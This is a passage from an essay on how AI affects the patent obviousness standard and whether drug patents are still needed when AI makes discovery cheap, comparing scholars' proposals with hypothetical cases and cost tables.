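If AI becomes good at solving problems, the human contribution may lie in finding them. Yuan Hao therefore proposes that courts focus on the "problem finder", a person, instead of the "problem solver", an AI system. If a court found that the problem was previously unknown, identifying it could be enough to show inventiveness, even if any competent model could then have solved it.

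The proposal has some basis in existing law. Hao cites *In re Omeprazole*, a 2007 trial court decision that found it would not have been obvious to identify the causes of certain problems and solve them as the patents described. The leaking vial case is similar. But in both cases the court considered the discovery together with the solution, whereas Hao would let the discovery count by itself.

Ni points to two recent Federal Circuit decisions as obstacles to this change. In *Janssen v. Teva* (2024), the court held that the motivation to make an invention need not come from the problem the inventors recognised. In *ImmunoGen v. Stewart* (2025), it held that a drug dosing regimen could be obvious even though the specific problem the inventors addressed was unknown.

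Congress could overturn both rulings, and a foreign court need not follow them. Their reasoning is still persuasive, because if people already had a reason to make a product, a patent would take the product from them merely because someone found another reason to make it. Ni adds that AI can detect hidden patterns and may soon also make problems easier to find. In that case, Hao's proposal would only postpone the difficulty.

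Ni's criticism is consistent with his advice that applicants should rely on newly discovered drug targets, because a chemist who doesn't know about a target will seldom have another reason to make a molecule that fits it. A newly discovered problem is therefore most convincing as evidence when nobody had an independent reason to make the product.

### One ship coating, three standards

A hypothetical case shows where the proposals lead to different results. A company patents a ship coating containing compound Q, which stops barnacles from settling on the hull. Coating chemists ordinarily use a cheap public model, which ranked Q 6,000th. A platform that only three firms rent ranked Q second, and four of its top five suggestions usually work. The company used neither and instead trained its own model on 40,000 of its failed hull tests. That model ranked Q first.

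In a second version of the case, everything is the same except that the ordinary public model also ranked Q second, with the same 80% record.

| Standard | Ordinary model ranks Q 6,000th | Ordinary model ranks Q second |
|---|---|---|
| Skill rises with ordinary tools | Patent | Refusal |
| Best available model | Refusal | Refusal |
| Reinbold's questions, applied to the company's own data | Patent | Patent |
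| Reinbold's questions, applied to ordinary models and data | Patent | Refusal |

The best-available standard and the first proposal give different answers only in the first version. Three firms could easily have used the platform to find Q, but the rest of the industry had no reason to try it. Refusing the patent would keep Q free for everyone to use, but it would mean judging the company by a tool that hardly any of its competitors used. The refusal would be easier to defend if those three firms did nearly all the industry's research, but the platform might then count as ordinary anyway.

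Reinbold's test gives its worst result in the second version. The company gets its patent because an ordinary chemist could not have chosen its 40,000 private results, even though the same chemist would have found Q in a public model's list. Haque and colleagues would admit evidence about the value of those results, and that evidence would make the same mistake more likely. If the court considers ordinary models and data instead, Reinbold's test gives the same answers as the first proposal, so there is little reason to adopt it separately.

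Hao's proposal would not help the company in either version, because shipowners have always known about barnacles. But suppose the company had discovered that barnacles settle only where a film of bacteria has formed, and had chosen Q because it kills the bacteria. Hao would count that discovery in the company's favour even in the second version, where any coating chemist would have used Q without knowing about the film.

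The first proposal does best in this comparison, although the example makes it easy to apply by stating which model is ordinary. In practice, the parties would dispute which model is ordinary, and Ni's complaint about the lack of workable steps is strongest on this point.

### Who could make these changes?

American courts could raise the level of ordinary skill as tools improve under existing law. The *GPAC* factors include the sophistication of the technology, and nothing in section 103 prevents a judge from hearing evidence about the AI that people in a field use. Courts could also credit the skilled person with the combined knowledge of a team. Ni notes that lower courts have created new kinds of objective indicia before, such as experts' disbelief that an invention would work. They could therefore add specialised training data as another kind, although they would have to loosen the nexus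 requirement first.

If presuming that ordinary AI is uncreative conflicts with *KSR*, a lower court could not adopt that presumption unless the Supreme Court or Congress changed the law. Openly adopting the best-available standard would require legislation because section 103 refers to "ordinary skill". Replacing the skilled person with a machine would probably require legislation too, as would Ni's proposal to replace nonobviousness for drugs with a test that includes commercial viability.

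It is less clear whether courts could adopt Hao's proposal. The full Federal Circuit could overrule *Janssen* and *ImmunoGen*, but section 103 would still require courts to judge the claimed invention as a whole, not just the problem behind it.

In Europe, the inventive step requirement is part of a treaty, the European Patent Convention, which is harder to amend than a national statute. *Artificial intelligence as a tool for research and development* (Trabucco, 2024) reports that several scholars think AI calls the core principles of European patent law into question. But treating the skilled person as someone who uses ordinary AI would not require an amendment, because the appeal boards already decide what that person knows and would do.

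A patent office can do less, but it can act sooner. The USPTO could tell examiners what evidence shows that a tool is ordinary, and Haque and colleagues think it could keep its own dated models without waiting for Congress. It could also reward applicants who voluntarily disclose their use of AI. Ni mentions Tabrez Ebrahim's proposal to offer them faster examination and lower maintenance fees.

Perritt would have the patent office take official notice that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek are available to skilled people, which means examiners could accept this without further evidence. That is reasonable, but official notice should not extend to what a chemist would have done with one of these tools on a particular problem. An examiner would still have to support that with evidence from the field.

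## Are patents still needed if AI makes inventing cheap?

If a higher obviousness standard meant that most patents were refused, the public would lose out only if those patents would have done some good. Patents cost the public money, because an owner can usually charge more than competing firms would and somebody has to pay for patent offices and lawsuits. The usual justification is that without patents some inventions would never appear, or would appear much later. If AI makes inventing cheap, more of those inventions will appear without patents.

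### The inducement view

The Supreme Court gave this justification in *Graham*. It wanted a way to identify inventions that nobody would devise or disclose "but for the inducement of a patent". *The Inducement Standard of Patentability* (Abramowicz and Duffy, 2011) argued that this idea should guide the whole law of obviousness. If an invention would have appeared anyway, society loses nothing by refusing the patent and avoids the harm that patents do.

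Abramowicz and Duffy add that the Court's sentence doesn't specify a time frame. Few inventions would stay undiscovered forever, so a patent often just makes one arrive sooner. Suppose the prospect of a patent leads a company to invent a valve in 2027 that someone would otherwise have invented in 2030. The public gets the valve three years early but pays the owner's price until the patent expires in 2047. If engineers with AI would have invented it by the end of 2027 anyway, the public gains only a few months in exchange for nearly twenty years of higher prices. Abramowicz and Duffy would still allow some patents that only speed up an invention, but the case for them weakens as the time saved shrinks.

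Courts have mostly ignored the inducement standard. They judge obviousness by asking what skilled people would have thought of. Abramowicz and Duffy would instead define the skilled person by economic incentives, much as courts use economics to define the "reasonable person" in accident law. An admiring review by Written Description (2011) said Abramowicz and Duffy were "probably stretching" the sentence from *Graham*. Judge Richard Posner once relied on the standard to invalidate a patent, but his full court vacated the decision in 1983. In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission summarised expert testimony that the standard was right in theory but too difficult to administer.

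Evidence of what ordinary AI tools can do might make it a little easier for an examiner to estimate whether a patent was necessary. If an ordinary model produces a design for $50 of computing time, someone would probably have made the invention without a patent. But the evidence would cover only the cost of finding the design, and getting a product to the public can cost far more.

### Who pays for the machines?

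Abbott doubts that inventors will still need patents once machines make everything obvious. Rai says AI would undermine the basic reason for intellectual property if it dramatically cut the cost of innovation *relative to the cost of copying* in every field. She does not expect this to happen in all fields soon.

AI helps copiers too, so the cost of inventing has to be compared with the cost of copying. Suppose a company spends $10 million designing a gearbox that a rival can copy for $1 million. If AI cuts both costs to a tenth, the inventor still spends ten times as much as the copier, but the difference falls from $9 million to $900,000. A few months' head start might be enough to earn that back.

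One objection to Abbott's conclusion is that somebody has to pay for the machines. If rivals could immediately copy whatever a model invents, customers would profit less from the inventions and pay less for the model, so its developer might never build it. This is a serious problem for a specialised system that only designs molecules. It matters less for a general model, because its developer also earns money from customers who use it for programming and office work. Even for the specialised system, patents on its output are a roundabout way to fund it, since the public would pay higher prices for thousands of products to finance one machine.

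A company also spends money developing a product after inventing it, but it doesn't need a patent to recover every such cost. The battery company from the earlier examples has to build a factory, and so does any rival that copies its battery. The inventor is at a disadvantage only when it pays for something that its rivals get for free.

### Cheap molecules and expensive trials

Clinical trials are the clearest example. Once a company has proved that a drug is safe and effective, a generic manufacturer can usually rely on that proof and show only that its version is equivalent. The first company therefore pays for trials that its competitors can rely on, even if an AI system found the molecule in an afternoon.

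Estimates of the cost of developing a drug range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, depending on the type of disease and the source of the data, according to an article by Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues that Ni cites. PhRMA's average of $2.6 billion falls within that range, though PhRMA is the drug companies' own association. An article defending drug patents in Landslide (2025), an American Bar Association magazine, cites a Congressional Budget Office figure of up to $2 billion. It also reports that nearly 90% of drugs entering clinical trials fail, consistent with PhRMA's figure that 12% win approval.

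At that rate, a company must start trials on about eight candidates for every drug it gets approved. This affects which uses of AI would save the most money. As an invented example, suppose finding a candidate costs $20 million and testing it costs $100 million.

| Effect of AI | Candidates tested per approval | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None: 12% succeed | 8.3 | $1,000 million |
| Finding a candidate becomes free | 8.3 | $833 million |
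| The success rate doubles to 24% | 4.2 | $500 million |
| Both | 4.2 | $417 million |

Making discovery free would cut the total cost by only a sixth, while doubling the success rate would cut it by half. AI that predicts which drugs will fail would therefore weaken the case for drug patents more than AI that invents molecules. Even in the last row, the first company spends $417 million, and a copier avoids nearly all of that expense.

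Drug companies have said for decades that they need more protection because research has become slower, riskier and more expensive. Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* (2025), by the legal adviser Christopher Garrison, argues that if AI reverses that trend, the same reasoning implies that they need less. But Garrison also considers the opposite danger, that AI makes new drugs obvious and companies stop paying for vital research because they can't patent the results.

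AI might halve the amount a company needs to recover, while at the same time a higher standard of obviousness removes its patent altogether. The standard is badly suited to deciding which drugs need a patent, because an obvious molecule costs as much to test as an inventive one. The inducement view therefore doesn't always favour a higher bar. It could support protecting a drug that any chemist would have thought of, if nobody would otherwise have tested it.

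### Quinn's warning about fast followers

Gene Quinn, a patent attorney and prominent advocate of strong patents, puts the industry's fear bluntly. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (2026), he warned that AI could help deliver new medicines but also "weaken the economic foundation" that makes discovering them possible. As the title suggests, his concern is the disclosure that patents require. A follow-up in November, IPWatchdog's *AI and Drug Patents* (2026), was about "super-fast followers", rivals who analyse published inventions and quickly file applications on related molecules.

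The threat is plausible because a patent application usually becomes public years before the drug reaches the market, and a rival can ask a model for variants the day the application is published. Some rivals also have cheaper trials. Fierce Biotech's *How did they get there first?* cites an estimate that trials cost 50–60% less in China and a report that Chinese companies recruit patients two to three times faster than American ones.

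But fast followers are partly a reason to raise the standard. Once the first molecule is public, a skilled chemist with an ordinary model might find many of its variants obvious, so the followers could not patent them. A follower could still sell a variant that the first company's claims did not cover, but it would have to pay for trials and would then face copiers itself. Quinn's warning is more worrying when the first company's own molecule is obvious, because that company could not patent it either.

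### Exclusivity, prizes and secrecy

Syed, in *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025), takes almost the opposite view from Quinn. Drug research produces knowledge of a compound and, later, clinical data on whether it works. Syed argues that the data matters more economically and that patents protect it only indirectly and incompletely. Syed also argues that a revised form of regulatory exclusivity "can and entirely should suffice" for clinical testing.

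Regulatory exclusivity bars the drug regulator, for a fixed period, from approving a copy based on the first company's data. A company earns it by testing a drug, so it doesn't matter whether the molecule was obvious or a machine invented it. Rai also thinks that if safety testing becomes the main remaining expense, incentives tied to that testing may be more useful than patents.

The present terms of regulatory exclusivity would probably be too short to replace patents. American law gives most new small-molecule drugs five years and biologics, such as antibodies, twelve. Johnson & Johnson (2025), which defends the current system, says patents protect a drug for about 14 years on average after it reaches the market. The length of that protection may be poorly chosen. Durvasula and Ouellette found that companies hold many more patents per drug than they used to, but that the time before generic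 competition has barely changed. They found no evidence that the variation in this time between drugs served any policy goal. A fixed term might do no worse and would leave less to litigate.

Exclusivity stops a rival from relying on the first company's data, but not from running its own trials on the same molecule. The expense of trials usually deters rivals, but it would deter them less if AI made trials cheaper or more likely to succeed. A patent on the molecule would stop rivals even if they ran their own trials.

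Under a prize system, a government could pay a company for an approved drug and then let anyone make it, so patients would get low prices from the start. But the government would have to decide how much each drug is worth and convince companies that a future government will pay. Garrison suggests linking protection and prices to how much a company invested, which would avoid judging how inventive the company was. But a company paid according to its spending has little reason to economise.

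Rai also mentions Ted Sichelman's proposal for "commercialization" patents, which would go to someone who commits to bringing an unprotected invention to market. Such a patent could help if a database of AI-generated text had already disclosed a promising molecule and made an ordinary patent impossible.

Companies can also keep their work secret. PurdyLucey's *Patents in the Age of AI*, a law firm's blog post, notes that companies can license trade secrets much as they license patents, but that trade secrets have less clear boundaries and can be more complex to enforce. Secrecy suits a model, its training data or a manufacturing process. It can't protect a drug's molecule for long once the drug is on sale, because rivals can analyse it, but it can give a company more time before then. Fierce Biotech describes a lawyer who coaches small companies on hiding parts of their research, or even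 misdirecting competitors.

If a higher standard of obviousness led more companies to keep their inventions secret, the public would lose some of the disclosure that *Graham* treats as a purpose of patents. The loss would be smaller if rivals could soon work out the secret with their own AI, and larger if the secret consisted of failed trials that nobody else could reproduce cheaply.

### Inventive commercial viability

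Ni would keep patents for drugs but replace nonobviousness with a new test, "inventive commercial viability". A molecule would have to be technically inventive and also have a realistic chance of becoming a medicine. Ni reasons that drug patents exist to persuade companies to pay for trials, and that a patent on a molecule with no prospect of approval can't do this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would assess the science and the USPTO would make the legal decision:

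1. A company that relies on AI tells the FDA about its model, training data and training process, in return for a faster review. The FDA evaluates the molecule, partly with cell tests and computer models, and compares it with similar compounds in its records.
2. The company applies for permission to start human trials, which the FDA reviews within the usual 30 days. Permission counts as a sign of commercial viability.
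3. The FDA sends selected findings to the USPTO, which decides whether to grant the patent. The USPTO can accept the FDA's opinion on inventiveness or develop its own benchmarks.

This division of labour has some advantages. The FDA has more scientific expertise than the USPTO, and companies tell it far more because they need its approval. The FDA must keep much of this information confidential, but Ni points out that it can already share some with other agencies under written agreements. Companies also submit test results to the USPTO voluntarily to overcome obviousness rejections, even though the results become public.

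However, permission to start trials is weak evidence that a drug is commercially viable. It normally takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and most candidates then fail in the trials. Permission also gives the USPTO no evidence of whether enough patients or insurers would buy the drug.

The plan also comes late in the process, since companies usually file before they begin the animal studies that the FDA wants to see. Rai argues that where safety testing is expensive, companies need patents before the regulator's review as an incentive to pay for the tests. She also cites evidence that early patents help start-ups raise money. The USPTO could accept applications early and decide them later, but investors would then have to fund the studies without knowing whether the company would get a patent.

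Rai's own proposal could work earlier, before the regulator decides whether the product is safe enough to sell. An applicant would have to show that an invention was scientifically reliable, either by testing it or by describing a sound method of discovery, and would get some protection against obviousness challenges in return.

Ni's plan doesn't fully avoid the question of obviousness either. When the FDA compares a new molecule with known ones, someone has to decide how large a difference is enough. If the USPTO rewards unusual structures alone, companies will have a reason to propose strange molecules. If it considers whether the difference was hard to arrive at, it will need to know what ordinary chemists could have done with their tools.

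Emphasizing viability can also conflict with the inducement view. A few years of exclusivity may be enough for a company to test a molecule that is almost certain to succeed, but the company may need a patent before it will risk money on one with a 5% chance of treating a neglected disease. Both molecules might qualify under Ni's low threshold, which is permission to start trials. If the USPTO raised the threshold to make viability more meaningful, it could refuse patents on the drugs that companies are least likely to develop without them.
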